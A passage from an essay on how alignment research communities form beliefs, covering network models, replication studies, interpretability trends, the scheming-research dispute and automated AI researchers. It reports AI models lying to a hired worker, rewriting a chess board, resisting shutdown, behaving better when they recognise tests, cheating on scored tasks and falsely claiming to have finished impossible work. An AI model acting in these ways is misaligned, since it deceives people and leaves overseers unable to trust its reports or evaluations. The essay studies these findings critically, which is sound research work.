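Dense links helped here because the informed scientists were right. If they had been wrong, their verdict would presumably have spread just as fast. The simulation also leaves out the cause of the trouble in Zollman's model, because new evidence keeps arriving whichever theory the scientists favour. Hallgren and colleagues point out that their simulated scientists don't choose experiments, and that the study didn't test the value of keeping an unpopular theory alive. Together, the two models suggest that dense links are most dangerous when opinions decide which evidence people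 collect.

### Evidence from biomedicine and physics

The best data on linked communities and unreliable results come from biology. Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019), in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, compared 51,292 published claims that a drug increases or decreases a gene's activity with a large set of robotic experiments, which were independent of the earlier publications. A claim counted as replicated if the experiments showed an effect in the same direction.

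Danchev and colleagues studied the research communities behind 2,493 claims that had support from several papers and a consistent effect in the automated experiments. A community was centralised if a few authors had written many of the papers on a claim. The odds of replication were 64% lower for claims from the most centralised communities than for claims from the least centralised. For example, a 75% chance of replication would fall to about 52%, roughly the same as guessing the direction of the effect.

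Papers with authors in common agreed with each other 99% of the time, while papers by separate teams agreed 89%. But the more consistent findings were not more reliable. A claim with many supporting papers from a centralised community was about as likely to replicate as a claim from a single paper, so the additional papers added almost no information. The correlation formula predicts this pattern.

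The study doesn't prove that centralisation caused the failures. A strong, real effect may attract many independent teams because it is easy to find, while a doubtful one may interest only the group that first reported it. Danchev and colleagues adjusted for how much each effect varied between experimental conditions, but that only partly solves this problem. The comparison with alignment is also limited because drug effects have a direction that a robot can check. The closest parallel in alignment is probably the studies of scheming, which researchers quoted by Transformer say come largely from overlapping authors. The biomedical results are a good reason for separate teams to repeat those studies, but they don't show that the studies are wrong.

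Replication also has limits as a test. *Scientific discovery in a model-centric framework* (Devezer, Nardin and colleagues, 2018) simulated scientists looking for the true explanation of some data. Some tested small changes to the accepted theory, some ignored it and tried anything, and some repeated the previous experiment. Communities could reproduce their results and still fail to settle on the truth. No single strategy was best at everything, and a mixture did best overall. The simulated scientists had no links to particular colleagues, so the study supports using a variety of methods but doesn't show which pattern of communication works best.

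Dense links may reduce that variety. *Social Connection Induces Cultural Contraction* (Wu, Li and Evans, 2018) found that as collaboration between universities became denser, physicists covered a narrower range of topics. Shared topics also lead people to collaborate, but the effect of collaboration on topics was stronger. A narrower range isn't necessarily worse, since physicists may have dropped ideas that did not work. James Evans also co-wrote the study of drug claims, so the two teams aren't entirely independent.

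### When close links help

Most of the evidence against dense links also shows a benefit from them. In Becker and colleagues' groups with equal links, the typical person's error fell by about a quarter, from 0.99 to 0.76 standard deviations, a much larger improvement than in the group's average. A researcher choosing a project will usually choose better after talking to colleagues, even if the field as a whole learns little from the conversation.

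Corrections travel along the same links as mistakes. In the DeGroot model, if the source is right and the evidence is misleading, mixing spreads the better view to people the source never reached. Among the drug claims, those with the most support in the literature replicated 46% more often than chance would predict, compared with 19% for those with little support. Scientists can correct one another this way only if they learn about each other's results, but the correction worked much less well in centralised communities.

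Danchev and colleagues also cite research showing that repeated collaborations are more productive than new ones because the partners spend less effort on coordination. In some of Weatherall and O'Connor's ring-shaped communities, even conformity helped, cutting the time needed to adopt the better option by a quarter or more with little loss of accuracy. Researchers who expect very capable AI within a few years could reasonably accept some added risk of error to move faster.

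How much risk is worth taking depends on the problem. Wu and colleagues describe a contest in which 733 programmers tried to write a better program for comparing genetic sequences. Some could see and reuse one another's intermediate solutions, while others worked in secret. Sharing led programmers to follow the early leaders and try fewer approaches, but it also produced better results. Wu and colleagues think sharing helped because the problem was fairly simple, and suspect it could do harm on a complex one, where early success is a poorer guide to what will eventually work.

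The programmers in the contest could also measure how well each solution worked, an advantage that much alignment research lacks. Researchers who share a technique for finding faults in a current model can often check quickly whether it works, and close links should help them improve it. But nobody can run that check on a shared view about which agenda will matter for superintelligent systems, so an agenda that becomes popular early can stay popular for years even if it is no good.

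Crowding can also be useful at some stages of a field and wasteful at others. Wu and colleagues review earlier research on biomedicine, which found that scientists who concentrated on popular drugs and mechanisms made efficient progress while little had been tested. In mature areas they wasted effort, because many popular ideas had already failed in unpublished experiments that other teams kept repeating. Alignment is a young field, which favours some concentration, but its researchers will avoid this waste later only if they publish their failures now.

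## Research fashions and AI assistants as shared influences

Alignment researchers have publicly debated whether shared influences are already misleading them, first over the popularity of mechanistic interpretability and then over studies of scheming. AI assistants are a newer influence that can reach everyone in the field at once.

### Why interpretability became popular

Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours says that mechanistic interpretability, which traces a model's behaviour to particular internal parts, grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years.

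Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott criticized this enthusiasm in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They wrote that the attention the approach gets should depend on its results, not mainly on "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". They consider the results poor, and one of their examples is saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly determined a model's decision. In 2020, researchers who replaced some of what a model had learned with random numbers found that the maps barely changed.

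Hendrycks and Hiscott also doubt that the goal is achievable. A modern model's weights take up terabytes, so any explanation short enough for a person to grasp will leave out most of the unusual cases, where many of the dangers lie.

A month earlier Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had published an essay defending interpretability research. He hoped for something like an MRI scanner for AI within five to ten years. He also expected interpretability to help biologists understand the patterns that models find in DNA and proteins, and to let people use AI where the law requires an explanation for each decision. Alignment researchers have a more basic reason to want interpretability, since looking inside a model may be the only way to distinguish between aims that produce the same behaviour.

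Both sides have a stake in the debate. Anthropic has invested heavily in interpretability. Hendrycks works on representation engineering, the rival approach that he and Hiscott recommend, which looks for patterns across many neurons at once instead of tracing individual parts.

Their essay has much more evidence about interpretability's results than about why it became popular. They also suggest a second cause, that mathematically minded people like the idea of a complete explanation. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, two academics quoted in Transformer, had joked about a third in 2024: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza."

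Grants and co-authorship from Anthropic and its allies can't explain most of the interpretability boom at the three main machine-learning conferences. Even if all 120 safety papers that credited Open Philanthropy and all 51 with an Anthropic author were about interpretability, they would make up only about a quarter of the 657 interpretability papers there. Other researchers may still have followed Anthropic's example, or trained at a fellowship without crediting its funder in their papers.

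### Google DeepMind's partial retreat

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers announced that they would give less priority to sparse autoencoders, then the field's most fashionable tool. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features. Researchers hope each feature will match a concept people recognise. That December, Nanda (2025) described a wider change in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. His team would choose problems that matter for safety and measure whether its methods helped, instead of aiming to reverse-engineer whole networks.

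The team gave its reasons in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It had spent much of 2024 on autoencoders, judging them by how accurately they reproduced a model's activity with few features, but it was unclear what a better score meant. The team learned more from practical tasks. For example, it had expected detectors built from autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. Autoencoders were still good at finding things nobody had thought to look for.

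The team's main example of useful work comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to misbehave 0% of the time in Anthropic's usual alignment tests, but it had also become much better at recognising tests. When researchers weakened the internal signal associated with that recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. They found the best version of the signal by comparing the model's activity on a single pair of prompts, and autoencoders did not produce a better one.

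Google DeepMind concluded that autoencoders did not seem useful enough "to justify the field's levels of investment". This supports Hendrycks and Hiscott's view that researchers had put too much into at least one technique, but it doesn't show that Anthropic or its funders were the reason. It also shows that researchers can leave a fashionable line of work, since a leading team ran its own tests, disliked the results and publicly changed direction.

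The retreat from ambitious reverse-engineering could become a fashion too. Nanda has trained many newcomers, and his team is urging other researchers to follow it. Wiblin reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead". The team is more cautious in its own post, where it accepts that ambitious reverse-engineering might work with more time and calls it one bet among several. Someone who hears only "probably dead" may abandon the work without looking at the evidence.

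*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects to the new standard itself. It argues that if researchers judge interpretability by its scores on practical tasks, they will keep the methods that raise scores and drop the ones that produce understanding. The danger is real, but researchers can also test understanding. In one experiment that the Google DeepMind team recommends as an example to follow, researchers trained a hidden goal into an AI model, and colleagues who did not know the goal tried to discover it.

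### Telling influence from good evidence

An agenda may be popular because of good results, influential supporters or both. The order of events can help distinguish these causes. Growing interest is probably a response to evidence if it follows several teams reproducing a result, and probably not if it follows a famous researcher's essay with no new result.

If Anthropic and its allies drove the interest in interpretability, the topic should be more common in papers with ties to them than in other safety papers. The conference data would allow this comparison, but nobody appears to have published one.

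The best evidence of influence may be how researchers respond to failures. Those who follow the evidence should lose interest after a convincing negative result, whoever obtained it, while those who follow a leader will wait until the leader loses interest. Several of the failures that Hendrycks and Hiscott list were public by 2023, and interest kept growing. That could reflect influence, or a reasonable hope that autoencoders would work better than the older techniques that had failed. A count of new autoencoder projects before and after each of Google DeepMind's two announcements would be more informative, especially if it separated projects by Nanda's former fellows from the rest.

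### The dispute over scheming

The comparison between scheming research and ape-language research comes from *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), whose twelve authors all worked at the British government's AI Security Institute. In the 1970s several teams believed they had taught apes to use language. Their evidence was largely memorable examples, such as a chimpanzee named Washoe signing "water bird" on first seeing a swan. The psychologist Herbert Terrace then recorded and counted everything his own chimpanzee, Nim, signed. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it, and funding for the research collapsed after he published.

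Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in work on scheming: anecdotes, missing control conditions, unclear theories and exaggerated language. In a widely repeated story, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and lied to get past a test meant to keep out bots. Retellings often omit that a researcher suggested the website and did the browsing for the model. In a study of AI models playing chess, the definition of hacking included unexpected moves, which may simply have been bad ones. (Summerfield and colleagues do accept the study's result for OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its games.)

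They also argue that a frightening story can make ordinary behaviour look sinister. Researchers might tell a model to finish a task at all costs, then tell it to shut down. If it sometimes keeps working, they may report that it resists shutdown. A model given conflicting instructions about which dessert to recommend might waver in the same way without alarming anyone.

They observe that most of these papers come from a small set of overlapping authors, but they give no count. Even an exact count would prove little, because the first people to take an interest in any new subject write most of its early papers. The overlap would matter more if other teams got weaker results from the same experiments.

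A co-author of four of the criticised papers welcomed the criticism and agreed that claims about how often models misbehave need control conditions. But he defended single examples for other purposes. If a developer says that its model always follows certain rules, one clear violation disproves the claim without a control group. He also rejected the complaint about words such as "pretend" and "want", arguing that even if a model only plays a character, users mostly deal with that character, so its apparent beliefs and aims matter for safety.

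The two sides mostly agree on controls, and their remaining disagreement is largely about language. The criticism also came from within the field, since the AI Security Institute is the largest employer on McAleese's list. Some later work meets the higher standard, including the 2026 study of reward-seeking by OpenAI and Apollo Research. That study came from the same close community, so an independent repetition would still be valuable. It would be particularly strong if sceptics and believers agreed in advance on what counts as scheming, then classified the same transcripts without knowing which condition each came from.

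### Hostile replication and outside reviewers

Independent checks of this kind seem to be rare. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attack on its central claim. Nine of the ten discussed their limitations seriously. The study was a pilot, and Navaie classified every paper himself. With so few papers, the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28%.

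Navaie proposes a code of eight principles for the field. Researchers would register their plans in advance, publish failed results and keep a list of what remains uncertain. For any major safety claim, they would also commission at least one "hostile replication", in which an independent team tries to break the result. Critics' reports would normally appear beside the original paper.

Hostile replication is the best response to the worry about overlapping authors, because it replaces speculation about their motives with a second result. It would also be difficult, because senior researchers are already scarce and outsiders can't repeat an experiment on a model that a company keeps private. Navaie acknowledges that a group that adopts the code alone may put itself at a disadvantage, and suggests that journals, funders and laboratories adopt it together. A sensible start would be to require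 replication only for results that companies or governments use to decide whether a model is safe to release.

A reviewer from another field can question assumptions that everyone in alignment shares. Researchers in language processing, for example, can recognise when an interpretability paper repeats older work. But outside reviewers are less independent than they look if they consult the same AI assistant that the authors used to write the paper.

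### How alignment researchers use AI assistants

No recent survey seems to show how many alignment researchers use AI assistants, or for what. *Results from a survey on tool use and workflows in alignment* dates from December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT was released. The people who ran it were already using language models for writing and brainstorming, and wanted to build better tools for alignment researchers.

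Surveys of other fields give a rough idea of current use. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 social scientists in February and March 2026 and found that 81% had tried chatbots in their research, but only 20% had adopted coding agents, which write and run analysis code themselves. Alignment researchers program more and study these systems for a living, so their use is almost certainly higher.

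Some authors describe their use of AI in their papers, and the practices they report vary widely:

- For *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of how AI companies change their safety frameworks, a Claude model first classified 710 commitments. Claude models also did the repeat classifications that tested the first results. The author settled every disputed case personally.
- The author of *A Self-Improving Architecture for Dynamic Safety in Large Language Models* (2025) used Google's Gemini to help draft three sections, and Claude to analyse code and support the design of experiments.
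- The researchers behind *ThinkSafe* (2026), a method for training safer reasoning models, used assistants for grammar, formatting and rewording, but not for ideas or experiments.

Three papers are too few to show what is typical, and authors may leave out embarrassing uses. The papers do show that assistants sometimes help with decisions that affect results, such as how to design an experiment or classify a document. Language models also help select newcomers to the field, since MATS uses them to screen applicants.

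Most of this assistance probably comes from a few companies. Woods (2026), in *Ask CSAIL*, asked MIT computer scientists which tools they used and found that Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex were the default coding assistants. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also employ many safety researchers and sell the models that safety researchers study. An assistant that favoured its maker's research agenda could therefore influence people who have never worked for that company. Nobody appears to have tested whether any assistant does so.

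Everyone in a field can use the same AI assistant, however large the field grows, whereas a mentor or grantmaker can reach only some of them. Newcomers who all use the same assistant may therefore add few independent opinions.

### A simulation of science with one adviser

*Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) simulates what happens when a whole research community consults one AI system. Each of 100 agents represents a research team whose strategy consists of 20 yes-or-no decisions, such as which data to use or how to run a trial. The agents look for the combination that works best, but each can explore only some of the decisions (ten in the main version) without help.

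In every round, an agent has a 10% chance of looking at the agents it is linked to and copying the most successful one if that would improve its results. Otherwise it either tries changing one decision itself or consults the AI. The AI can advise on only 10 of the 20 decisions, the "computational" ones. It recommends the current choices of the most successful agent in the community, and the agent consulting it adopts them if they help.

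The value of this advice depends on how separate the computational decisions are from the other ten. Fazelpour and colleagues measure this as:

Separateness = dependencies within each half / all dependencies

In the main version, the value of each decision depends on that decision and nine others. A separateness of 0.8 means that, on average, eight of these ten are in the same half. At 0.8 or above, the adviser improved the community's final results, especially when agents used it at low or moderate rates. At 0.7 or below, it made little difference to them at best, and worsened them when agents used it heavily.

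The adviser also reduced diversity by 25% on average. Fazelpour and colleagues measured diversity as the number of decisions on which two agents typically differed, summed over time. Nearly all communities ended in complete agreement even without AI, so the adviser's main effect was to make them agree sooner. Agreeing sooner did no harm when it led them to a better strategy, but they often settled before finding one.

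The AI adviser's main benefit was speed. It produced large gains in the first tenth of the rounds, whether agents could explore five decisions themselves or 15. By the end, communities whose agents could explore five had kept a small benefit, while those whose agents could explore 15 had often done worse than they would have without AI. The more capable communities lost more because their own exploration was more valuable.

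Fazelpour and colleagues then tried two other kinds of advice. A randomised adviser copies a random member of the best-performing tenth instead of the single leader. A personalised adviser examines an agent's whole strategy and tells it which single computational decision to change.

| Adviser | Effect when the halves are separate | Effect when they are closely linked | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
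| Copies the single best agent | Helps, mainly at low or moderate use | None or harmful | 25% lower on average |
| Copies a random agent from the top tenth | Helps even at high use | None or harmful | Lower |
| Suggests one change for the particular agent | Helps, though slightly less than the randomised adviser when they are fully separate | Helps substantially | Unchanged or slightly higher at low use |

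Personalisation helps because a practice that works for the leading team may not suit another team's circumstances. For example, a method for training a model to be honest might depend on how its inventors collected their data. Fazelpour and colleagues tested this explanation with an adviser that still copied ten decisions at once, but chose the source that would work best for the agent asking. It did much better than the adviser that copied the leader. Personalised advice also worked better when agents focused their own exploration on the ten decisions the AI couldn't help with.

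These gains depend on the personalised adviser having exact information about how well every possible change would work. A version that sometimes made mistakes did only slightly worse, but no assistant has anything close to this level of information about alignment. The simulated agents can also recognise bad advice immediately, so they lose only the time they spent asking. A researcher who takes bad advice about which agenda will matter for future systems may not find out for years. Fazelpour and colleagues expect the real downsides to be greater than their model shows.

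A chatbot takes account of what a user explains about a project rather than simply copying the most successful team, so in that respect it is closer to the personalised adviser. But its advice also reflects its training, so it can give everyone the same bad idea even if no researcher had that idea first. The simulation is therefore most useful as a guide to which tasks are risky to delegate. Uniform advice is more likely to mislead researchers about what to measure or how to interpret the result than about how to fix a bug, because those choices depend on almost everything else in a project, while a bug fix is usually separate from its other decisions.

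### Automated alignment researchers

AI systems now also do some alignment research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, ran teams of five agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.8. Each team tried to train a small language model out of one fault, such as deception or sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). The agents started from a shared survey of the literature, proposed training methods and received scores on several tests. They posted their results and code to a forum all five could read.

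A score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

Score = (result after training − original result) / (perfect result − original result)

The overall score is the geometric mean across the tests, so a method that fails to improve any one of them gets zero.

In an experiment on sycophancy, removing the forum reduced the best score from 23.3% to 17.1%. For a model that originally gave good answers 60% of the time on a test, this is roughly the difference between reaching 69% and 67%. In another comparison, removing the literature survey reduced the score from 29.4% to 20.7%. Each figure comes from a single run, and the complete system's two scores, 23.3% and 29.4%, differ by about as much as the forum's apparent effect. Unless the comparisons differed in some other way, chance could explain that effect, so the result is weak evidence that sharing helped.

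The agents' ideas were very similar. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on better answers it had generated itself, and on power-seeking, 95% trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the dominant approaches in the literature. On two other faults, however, the agents switched to a different kind of training once it scored better.

The similarity did not clearly hurt their results either. Across the ten faults, teams that explored a wider range of ideas did not score higher. When Chen and colleagues accepted only ideas that a language model judged novel, scores on the original tests stayed the same or improved. In broader simulated conversations, the novel method did much better on power-seeking but worse on sycophancy.

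The agents also beat the best human idea for each of seven faults, after 6.4 hours on average. The human ideas came from 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, who spent up to eight hours each developing them. The comparison favours the agents because they could test and revise about 150 methods, while the researchers submitted their ideas untested. Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference to their results.

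All of this concerns faults that researchers can already measure. An agent on the agents' forum can see how well its colleagues' methods scored, so a bad idea doesn't survive for long. In most discussions on the Alignment Forum, readers have no such score and may rely on the author's reputation instead.

### Errors that copies of a model share

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, consider research that is harder to score. They worry about a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to show that the next one is safe. They argue that even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone, this plan could produce a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong.

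Training rewards agents for work that human reviewers approve of, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Copies of a model also share weights, training data and training methods, and may therefore make the same mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers by AI agents that each give some evidence that a new model isn't scheming, but all depend on the same theory of how models behave.

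Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose researchers initially give a model a 50% chance of scheming, and ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if the model isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming rise to 1,024 to 1 (2¹⁰ to 1), and the probability of scheming falls to 0.1%. Now suppose all ten rely on a theory that has a 10% chance of being wrong, in which case a scheming model would produce the same reassuring results as a safe one. The probability of scheming is then about 9%, and more papers based on the same theory could never bring it below that.

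People who share a theory can make the same mistake. Bowkis and colleagues think AI will make this problem worse by adding new sources of correlation and far more papers to combine, though they argue for this and haven't measured it. Their view doesn't contradict the success of the automated researchers. Chen and colleagues chose measurable faults partly because of this argument, and they warn that their results may not apply to research that is hard to supervise.

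Their experiment nevertheless has an example of the problem, because copies of Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the methods, checked the code for forbidden shortcuts and confirmed suspected cheating. They found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%, usually by agents that resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score. Both the agents and their inspectors could have missed any kind of cheating that Opus 4.8 fails to recognise, so 2.4% is best read as a minimum.

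The obvious remedy is to use models from different companies. For the mathematical work in *The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology* (2026), a study of science in general, some authors asked ChatGPT and Gemini for ways to prove their results, and another had Claude check the proofs for mistakes. This takes little effort and should catch errors peculiar to one model, but it will do less about errors that come from the published literature, because every company trains its models on much of the same text. Bowkis and colleagues also cite tests in which different companies' models had related faults. When the tasks were impossible, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished 29% of the time.

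Varying the instructions to a single model is easier still. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, an earlier experiment, gave each of nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a slightly different prompt so that they wouldn't all pursue nearly identical ideas. But when Chen and colleagues gave five agents different human ideas to start from, the results did not improve. Different prompts may widen the range of proposals, but the copies still share the model's blind spots.

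Human researchers can protect some of their independence by writing down their own hypothesis and plan before they consult an assistant. Nobody seems to have tested this on alignment researchers, and it doesn't guarantee original ideas. In Chen and colleagues' study, the 28 researchers had to come up with their own concepts, yet a language model rated their ideas slightly less novel than the agents' winning methods on both faults for which the study reports novelty scores. A first draft still records what each person thought before hearing the assistant's view. If many researchers kept such drafts, anyone could measure the assistant's influence by checking whether their plans became more alike after they consulted it.
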